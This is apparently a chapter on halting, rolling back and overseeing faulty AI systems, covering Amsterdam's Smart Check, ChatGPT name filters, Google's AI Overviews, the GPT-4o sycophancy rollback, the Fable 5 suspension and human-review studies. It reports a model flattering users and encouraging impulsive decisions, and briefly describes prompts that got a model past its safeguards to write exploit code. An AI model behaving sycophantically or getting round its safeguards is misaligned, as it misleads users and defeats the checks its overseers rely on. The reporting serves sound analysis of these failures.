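In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), a race direction learned on one prediction task also reduced bias on another, so a developer may not need a new direction for every use. The larger reductions in bias lowered accuracy somewhat. The improvement came mainly from reducing the direct effect of race, and much less from reducing bias through correlated features such as those in the postcode example. Steering may therefore leave much of the bias from proxies in place.

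Correcting bias inside a model can also appear more effective than it is. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a gender direction from models that recommend books and films. The internal measure of bias fell in all three tests, but according to the paper, removing the direction may redistribute the effect of gender on the recommendations instead of ending it. A developer who monitored only the internal measure could easily miss this, as happened with word embeddings.

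Reducing bias on one attribute can worsen it on another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested corrections on four dimensions of bias and found that reducing one sometimes increased others and sometimes reduced them too. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a study of other machine-learning systems in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for the rest in 57.5% of scenarios on average. Anyone who reduces racial bias therefore has to recheck for bias on age, sex and religion.

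### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into nearly all of these problems with a much simpler model than a chatbot. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications and reduce bias.

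The developers were careful. They chose a type of model whose workings people can follow and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also consulted the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and their advocates, and removed some variables in response to its objections. But in March 2022 the council told the city to abandon the project.

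Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later analysed the model, gives these figures for the original version.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

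The model was biased against people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures. It was biased against Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others counted as worth investigating, so no threshold could have made all four measures equal for both groups. These base rates are also doubtful, because they depend on staff judgement about which applications were worth investigating.

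The city chose the second measure, so that each group would bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. It then tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By this measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

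To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case counted. Suppose the data contained 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 were worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 were. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83 would give both groups about 50 cases worth investigating. Opposite adjustments to the remaining cases would keep each group's total at 100. The reweighted data would then give the model no basis for associating nationality, or anything that stands in for it, with a faulty application.

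In tests, the correction made the share of people wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap between the two groups in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the model might still discriminate against combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background.

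The city judged the result good enough for live use. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, it stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Between April and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

In live use, the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. But the city's own platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the number of false positives fell and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

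Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants, so the threshold was probably too low. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it flagged different groups. Some of the change may also have been chance, because there were so few applications. A correction that had equalised the groups on past applications did not do so on new ones.

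The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Shutting Smart Check down completely prevented it from wrongly flagging anyone else. But the city went back to its old process, in which caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

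## Blocking, rolling back and withdrawing a deployed system

Amsterdam ended its pilot by sending applications back to caseworkers. Companies whose AI systems serve hundreds of millions of people have also had to stop faults quickly, with measures ranging from blocking one person's name to withdrawing a whole model. Each measure targeted a category that software could already recognise, such as a name, a search phrase or a type of picture. The faulty outputs rarely matched these categories exactly, so the measures removed good outputs along with the bad and often left some of the bad in place.

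### Blocking one name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Whenever the name came up, the chat ended with an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor.

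ChatGPT had earlier produced damaging false stories about both men. In one, Hood had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually a whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct. Another cited a nonexistent Washington Post article and described Turley as having been accused of sexual harassment. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023, before the deadline, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica traces the name filters to that agreement. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismissed this explanation as speculation, and OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the names.

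A name filter compares the model's text with a list of names and cuts the answer off when it finds a match. This takes almost no time or computing, but the filter doesn't check whether a sentence is true. It blocks the true sentence "Brian Hood exposed corporate misconduct" along with the false story about him, and it would presumably let the false story through if the answer called him only "the mayor".

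The filters also caused trouble for people who had nothing to do with the original complaints. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and a teacher with a student of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, added the name in faint letters to a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped without any visible reason. A website could probably use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

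OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" about a week after the first posts on Reddit, and told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The other names stayed blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. None of the filters applied to OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, so a help chatbot built on the same model could still have repeated the story about Hood.

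*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), by the privacy organisation noyb, describes a complaint by a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, which took up his case, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block his name, which would also have blocked all other information about him. Weight editing could in principle correct a single date, but the methods that Yang and colleagues tested a year later still failed on many of the facts they were supposed to change.

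A later complaint, which noyb filed for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, had a better outcome for the user. ChatGPT had made up a story in which he was a child murderer. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the chatbot no longer gives this story when asked about him. noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web for a name, and suspects that the data behind the false story are still in the training set. If so, the search did more than a filter could have, because it gave users correct information instead of an error message. Without a search, though, the same model might still produce the story.

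### Removing the answer to one question

Google places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. According to TechSpot, the Guardian reported in early January 2026 that some of these summaries gave misleading health advice. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what doctors often recommend. Others gave the normal range for liver blood tests as a few numbers, but the right range depends on a patient's age, sex, ethnicity, medication and other illnesses. Someone with a serious liver problem could therefore have read the summary and skipped the follow-up appointment.

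By Sunday, 11 January, less than two weeks after the first report, Google had removed the summaries for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) reports that a summary still appeared when reporters typed "LFT reference range", using the common abbreviation for liver function test. A few hours after the Guardian published this, the reworded searches also stopped producing summaries. iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information* adds that Google still offered to run the question in AI Mode, a separate AI search tool. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that the original searches still produced no summaries that Tuesday.

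Google seems to have made the second removal because of the publicity about the reworded searches. If it has to block each wording separately, it has many to find. With four names for the test, five ways to say "normal range", three kinds of patient (men, women or unspecified) and two ways to begin the question, there are 120 possible searches. A filter that grouped searches by meaning would catch more of them, but it would also tend to block harmless searches such as "what does a liver function test measure?" Google doesn't comment on individual removals, so outsiders can't tell which method it used.

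Google and its critics also disagreed about whether there was a fault. Clinicians at Google reviewed the examples and concluded that in many cases the information was not inaccurate and was supported by good websites. Both sides may be right, because a correct range can still mislead a patient it doesn't apply to. A hallucination detector that compared the numbers with the source page would have found no error.

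Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google removed summaries only for specific search phrases, not for health searches in general. Google told the Guardian that it left up summaries on cancer and mental health because they linked to well-known and reputable sources. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removal but complained that it dealt with one search result and not the larger problem of AI health summaries. Ten months later her charity, now called Liver UK (2026), joined Cancer Research UK and others in asking the British government for safety standards. She said there were still "no consistent safeguards" to ensure AI health answers came from reliable sources.

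### Switching off a feature

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating any images of people. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the feature was three weeks old. Gemini had put people of colour into historical scenes where they would not normally have appeared, and some users accused it of bias against white people. Google announced the pause after an outcry on social media and apologised a day later, according to AP. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff that some responses had "shown bias" (Michigan Public, 2024).

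The fault arose because Google had tuned the image generator to avoid the problems of earlier ones and to show a diverse range of people, and in some cases the tool overcompensated. It should have varied the people in a picture of "a doctor" but not in a picture of, say, a medieval English king. No switch could make that distinction, because it depends on what the user asked for and on some knowledge of history. A program can much more easily recognise a request for a picture of a person, so Google blocked those requests instead.

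The pause therefore also blocked every unobjectionable picture of a person. It took very little engineering, but Google needed about six months to make the feature good enough to restore. Google's *New in Gemini* announced the feature's return in August 2024, first for paying users and in English, along with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google said that before the relaunch it had made technical improvements, built better test sets and had people try to provoke faults.

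In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of phone notifications for all news and entertainment apps, about a month after the BBC complained about them. One summary of BBC headlines had falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Before the suspension, Apple had promised to label the summaries more clearly. It kept them for other apps, such as messages. The suspension came with an operating system update, so phones without the update could go on producing news summaries.

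Apple lost much less than Google by stopping its feature, because a reader without a summary still sees the journalist's headline, which is a nearly perfect fallback and takes no extra work to provide. Apple brought the news summaries back later in 2025 with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. This left readers to catch the errors, although few would check a plausible headline.

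### Restoring the earlier version

OpenAI's reversal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is the best-documented attempt to use a rollback to stop a failure spread across many answers. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Sycophancy differs from hallucination and bias, but it was spread across answers in the same way.

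OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and users' comments over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The reversal was complete about four days after the update had reached everyone, whereas Cloudflare broke and repaired its network within 25 minutes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

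Before its release, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, which covered maths, coding and general usefulness, among other things. OpenAI also gave it to a small share of users, to compare their reactions with those of users on the old version, and they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user reactions, and released the update.

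The trial with users could not easily detect this fault, because people often enjoy flattery. A higher rating could mean that the model had become more helpful or more flattering. Training had the same weakness, because the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward score, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so there was no obvious single change to undo.

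User ratings could hide hallucinations in a similar way. A customer who is told she has 60 days to return her headphones will probably be happier with that than with the correct answer of 30 days, at least until she tries to return them.

OpenAI had tests for hallucination at the time, but used them mainly to track progress, not to block a release. After the rollback, it promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to hold back a new version, even when the evidence is imperfect and user trials look good. Stopping a system at this stage would disrupt users least, since nobody relies on a version that hasn't come out. But it depends on tests that catch the fault before release, and in this case they hadn't.

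### Why a rollback leaves old faults in place

A rollback can only undo what the update changed. Suppose a service gives 1,000,000 answers a day, and an update raises the share that are false from 2% to 3%. The new version makes 15,000 errors a day that the old one didn't, but corrects 5,000 of the old version's errors.

| False answers a day | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that both versions make | 15,000 | 15,000 |
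| Errors that only this version makes | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 30,000 |

Rolling back stops 15,000 false answers and brings back 5,000 others. Another 15,000 continue because both versions give them. Cloudflare's engineers had a faultless earlier version to restore, but this service does not.

The same limit applied to GPT-4o. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses", not as free of sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Users also lost any improvements from the update, which had included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

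Rolling back further usually makes things worse. The leading models now do much better on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge than those of April 2026, so a service that returned to a model from the spring would probably give more false answers. Rolling back may also replace one bias with another. GPT-3.5-turbo had the opposite racial bias to many later models, so an employer who restored it would have disadvantaged a different group of applicants.

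A rollback also requires that the old version is still available and still works with the rest of the system. The shop that rents its chatbot's model can't return to a version the developer has retired. Even if the developer still offers the old version, the shop may have rewritten the chatbot's standing instructions to suit the new one, and would then have to restore and test the old instructions too.

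### Withdrawing a whole model

The classic example of shutting down a system because of hallucination is Galactica, Meta's language model for scientific text. Users quickly got it to produce convincing articles full of fabrications, and Meta took down the public demonstration in November 2022, after three days, but left the model available to researchers. Hardly anyone could have come to rely on the demonstration in that time, so Meta lost little by switching it off.

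The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a company can now withdraw a major model and what else is lost with it, although the suspension had nothing to do with hallucination or bias. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a US government order to cut off access for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company announced the same day that it was removing the model for all customers, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners.

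The government was worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that several other models could find them too. If so, anyone could still have used one of those models to find them during the suspension.

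The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify customers' nationality in real time. Separating hallucinated answers from accurate ones is much harder, because no document can confirm each answer a chatbot gives the way a passport confirms nationality.

*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted 19 days and affected businesses, software developers and individual subscribers around the world. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers who used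 it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer.

Anthropic brought the model back with a narrower safeguard, a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The figure covers only this technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others.

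This arrangement comes close to a selective stop with a built-in fallback. It works because requests about software vulnerabilities have a recognisable subject, and because Anthropic accepts many false alarms, setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A service could similarly send doubtful factual questions to a second model or a web search, but the question about the headphones looks the same whether the chatbot will answer it correctly or not.

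### Why stopping gets dearer

Fable 5 had been out for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and customers could still use the company's other models. Stopping a system is more disruptive once people have arranged their work around it and given up the alternatives.

Suppose the shop's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day and gives false answers to 20 of them, while a clerk can answer 50 questions a day. On the day the chatbot starts, the shop still employs the 20 clerks who used to do the work. If the manager switches the chatbot off that evening, the clerks take over in the morning and every customer gets an answer. A year later, 16 of the clerks have left. If the manager switches the chatbot off then, the remaining four can answer 200 questions a day, and 800 customers get no reply. Switching it off still prevents 20 false answers a day, but it leaves 40 customers without help for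 each false answer prevented.

The manager could hire new clerks, but they would need weeks to learn the products. She could switch to another company's model, but someone would first have to test it with the shop's instructions and documents, and it would have errors of its own. She may well leave the chatbot running and hope that the fault is small. Dependence therefore makes a system harder to stop and also delays the decision to stop it.

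People who use a chatbot privately may have no clerks to take over if it is withdrawn. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this gave the company a greater responsibility. A person who confides in a chatbot every evening has no contract that promises a replacement. But that person is also especially exposed to a model that encourages impulsive decisions, so leaving a fault in place does more harm too.

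A company that stops its AI service loses sales and angers customers, while the harm from a false answer falls partly on other people, such as the patient who misreads her liver test or the mayor falsely said to have a criminal record. This gives the company a reason to prefer a narrow block to a wide one, even when the narrow block leaves most of the fault in place. Google's removal of a few search phrases fits that pattern, although Google also maintained that most of the answers were sound.

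### Copies that nobody can recall

Google withdrew its Gemma model from one of its own websites in 2025, within hours of a complaint, but the withdrawal affected only a small part of the model's use. According to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and supplied links to news articles that didn't exist. She published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 31 October. Late that day, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*).

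Google explained that people who weren't developers had been using Gemma on the website to ask factual questions, which it had never intended, according to Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* (2025). Removing Gemma from the website made such use less likely but did not change the model. Developers could still reach it through Google's API, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Anyone who asked the same version the same question about the senator through the API could have received the same kind of answer.

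Gemma is also an open-weight model, so anyone who has downloaded it can run it without connecting to Google. A correction comes as a new set of files, which people who have the old ones may never download. If Google takes the model off every website it controls, new users will find it harder to get, but existing copies will work as before. Cavus and colleagues were still running experiments on Gemma 3 4B in 2026.

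Customers had no copies of Fable 5. It ran on Anthropic's services and those of three large cloud companies, so a few organisations could end all authorised access to it. To withdraw an open-weight model, someone would have to find every person and company with a copy and persuade each of them to stop using it.

Derived models are even harder to find. A company can download a model, train it further on its own documents and release the result under another name. Google itself did this with MedGemma. Further training changes the weights, so a search for exact copies of the original files would miss the derived model. But it barely changed the H-neurons that Gao and colleagues studied, so a derived model could keep much of its parent's tendency to make things up. Its users may not know which model it came from.

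Errors can also spread without any copying of weights, because developers sometimes train a new model on text that an older model wrote. If the older model invented a criminal record for someone and that text ended up in the training data, the new model might repeat the story long after the older one had been withdrawn.

Only whoever runs an open-weight copy can switch it off. If the shop ran its own copy of Gemma, no order like the one for Fable 5 could take its chatbot away overnight, and no update from the developer could change its answers without warning. But the shop would have to discover the false refund deadlines itself, decide whether they were bad enough to justify stopping the chatbot, and find clerks to answer customers while it was off.

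## Overriding and reopening individual decisions

Many organisations already have a person who checks each output and can reject it, which looks like a selective stop. If a clerk at the shop read every answer before the chatbot sent it and held back the wrong ones, customers would still get all the good answers. Lawmakers also rely on this arrangement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

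The clerk needs evidence that doesn't come from the chatbot, such as the returns policy, because otherwise she can judge only whether an answer sounds right. She must also be able to recognize a wrong answer, and have the authority to block it and the time to check. If the chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day and each takes two minutes to check, the shop needs more than four clerks who do nothing else. If 20 of those answers are false, 49 of every 50 will be correct, and the clerks will find it hard to stay alert. If the policy page is out of date, they will approve every answer that repeats last year's deadline.

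### What oversight rules take for granted

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that an official be able to overrule the machine. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the official can overrule the system, understands how it works and weighs all the other information. Green argues that all of these policies assume people can recognise a bad output, and that most research suggests they can't do so reliably.

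The first kind of rule is easy to satisfy without real checking, because an official who approves everything still counts as a human in the process. The other two are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it independently. A clerk shows it if she misses a false answer because no filter flagged it, or follows the chatbot although the policy page in front of her gives a different deadline. Language models may make this worse, since their fluent explanations make their advice more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out.

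People accept bad advice and also overrule good advice. Green cites evidence that police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake and frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, so their overrides added their own bias.

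The usual remedies haven't helped much. In several studies that Green reviews, explanations led people to trust a system more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. He concludes that oversight rules give agencies a false sense of security and shift the blame for errors from the managers who chose the system to the staff who use it. He wants agencies to adopt an algorithm only after they have shown evidence that people can oversee it and submitted that evidence to public review. If an algorithm needs frequent overriding, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

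Green's evidence predates ChatGPT and is mixed. He notes that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, and that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Newer experiments show more clearly when reviewers succeed.

### Screening applicants with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct an AI system's racial bias in hiring. They recruited 575 people online in the United States and asked them to screen candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. The results cover the 528 who gave usable data. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified,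 and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

Participants did the first round alone. In the next three they saw simulated recommendations presented as coming from an AI system. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias either matched the average preference for white candidates that the researchers had measured in three real language models or reversed it. The table shows the results for the better-paid jobs. A shortlist counts as favouring white candidates if it includes both of them and only one of the other two.

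| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups alike when the recommendations were unbiased, and reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. The 90% figure sounds more extreme than it is, because every valid shortlist contained at least one person from each group. At that figure, a white candidate would get an interview about 95% of the time and an equally qualified candidate from the other group about 55% of the time. The ratio of those rates is 0.58, still far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

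Participants resisted a little when the bias was severe. According to HR Dive, lead author Kyra Wilson said people went along with the bias unless it was obvious. Doubts about the system helped only sometimes. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when a severe bias followed racial stereotypes about the job, but by 49% when the bias contradicted those stereotypes. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

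Some participants took an implicit association test before the screening. This test measures how quickly someone links, for example, white faces with high status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. These participants chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the shift was in which candidates people preferred for which jobs, so it doesn't show that the test made anyone less likely to follow the AI.

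The participants were not professional recruiters, and the researchers dropped about a third of the rounds, partly because of an error in how often the simulated system recommended each group. A recruiter who had to work with the people she hired might read more carefully. But careful reading would not have helped much, because the recommended candidates were qualified and never worse than the alternatives, so participants had no reason to overrule the advice.

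### Why the reviewer can't see the disparity

Every valid shortlist in the experiment had two people from one group and one from the other, so no single shortlist could reveal a bias. The bias was in how often the same group got two of the three places.

The same is true of the warehouse tool, which shortlists 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 270 of 1,000 from the other. Suppose ten recruiters divide these applicants equally and check every decision. Each sees 100 people from each group, with an average of 30 shortlisted from the first and 27 from the second. But chance variation is often larger than this difference of three, so about three of the ten recruiters would see the second group do better. They could reasonably report that the tool favours that group.

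Even a recruiter who knew about the gap couldn't repair it case by case. The second group has 730 rejected applicants, about 30 of whom lost their place because of the bias, but nothing in their files shows which ones. She could move 30 applicants from that group up the list, but she would be choosing them by group, and most would probably not be the ones who lost their place because of the bias.

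Someone has to add up the decisions of all ten recruiters to find the disparity, as Amsterdam's team did for the groups in Smart Check. That person also needs authority over the whole tool, because the remedy is to correct it or switch it off. Even conscientious recruiters can't fix this fault by overriding single decisions.

### Experts who check a wrong answer

Human reviewers should catch false answers more easily than bias, since each false answer is wrong by itself. Medicine has the most experiments on this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts looked at images of tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI, which corrected 29 mistakes and turned 38 right answers into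 wrong ones. The harmful changes stayed at about 7% of assessments under time pressure, but the pressure appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

A trial of an AI system for lung pathology had a much better result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), written by the system's developers, reports that when pathologists used the AI, their diagnoses improved more often than they got worse. Out of 5,264 assisted readings, 32 became less accurate, and in 12 of those the pathologist had clearly adopted a wrong suggestion.

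Both groups of experts could examine the tissue themselves, so the difference probably has more to do with the advice than with independent evidence. The lung system was wrong in only 120 readings (2.3%), so there were few bad suggestions to adopt. Even an expert may also feel unsure when estimating a percentage by eye and defer to a number on the screen.

These studies compare experts who have AI help with experts who don't. To judge whether a reviewer can stop an AI's errors, it is more important to compare the AI with a reviewer to the AI alone, and the evidence on that is weaker. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In another, it improved decisions about patient care, but doctors took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.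 None of them showed that doctors using the AI reliably did better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the advice didn't prevent this.

A good AI system is hard to improve by reviewing its answers, because reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those but also replaces 1% of the right answers with wrong ones. She removes ten errors and adds about ten, so the total stays about the same. If the system got 200 answers wrong, the same reviewer would remove 100 errors and add eight.

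An organisation can measure both of these rates by slipping answers it already knows to be right or wrong into the reviewer's queue. The shop's clerks would probably do well, because they can compare an answer with a written policy. A reviewer who must rely on her own memory or judgement will find it harder. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of doctors reading cases, reports both effects named in its title. An organisation that measured only average accuracy would miss the false reliance.

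### Decisions that outlast the system

Stopping a system, or putting a better reviewer in charge of it, protects only the people whose cases come later. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back, often tens of thousands of euros. It used a risk-scoring model to select applications for staff to check, and the model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The model was only part of the cause, because officials also applied the rules so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family its whole benefit.

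Switching off the model did not return any parent's money. Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for redress, and about 69,500 did, according to the Dutch government, though not all of them turned out to be victims. A special agency assessed each case individually and finished at the end of 2025, except for some parents who were hard to reach. Parents it recognised as victims received at least €30,000 and an average of €40,400, the government told parliament.

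A parliamentary inquiry reported on the affair in December 2020. More than five years later, in March 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, still dealt with compensation for further damage and with giving parents their own files. In July the ministry described the operation as moving towards completion, while newspapers were asking whether some parents had received too much.

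### Invented cases in court files

False text also outlasts the conversation that produced it. Lawyers and people who represent themselves have filed documents citing court decisions that a chatbot made up, and these documents stay in the court's records whatever happens to the chatbot.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the database, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The count leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. Many entries record only a warning, not a punishment. Members of the public help to find cases, so some of the growth may come from better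 searching.

The total rose from about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 1,398 in early May 2026, an average of roughly 155 to 160 cases a month. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters, so the problem may be easing.

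An invented citation is about the easiest hallucination for a person to catch, since anyone with a legal database can look it up. Yet 587 of the American entries involve lawyers, who are trained to check citations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes one such case, from Louisiana. A law clerk reviewing a first draft written by the chatbot Claude found fabricated quotations. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000.

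Some fabricated citations have affected legal decisions. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had used fabricated authorities. In April a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. Charlotin lists both cases. The losing side in each dispute got a second chance because someone had checked the citations and a higher court had the power to set the decision aside.

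Removing a false citation may also leave the false claim behind. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a cover-up.

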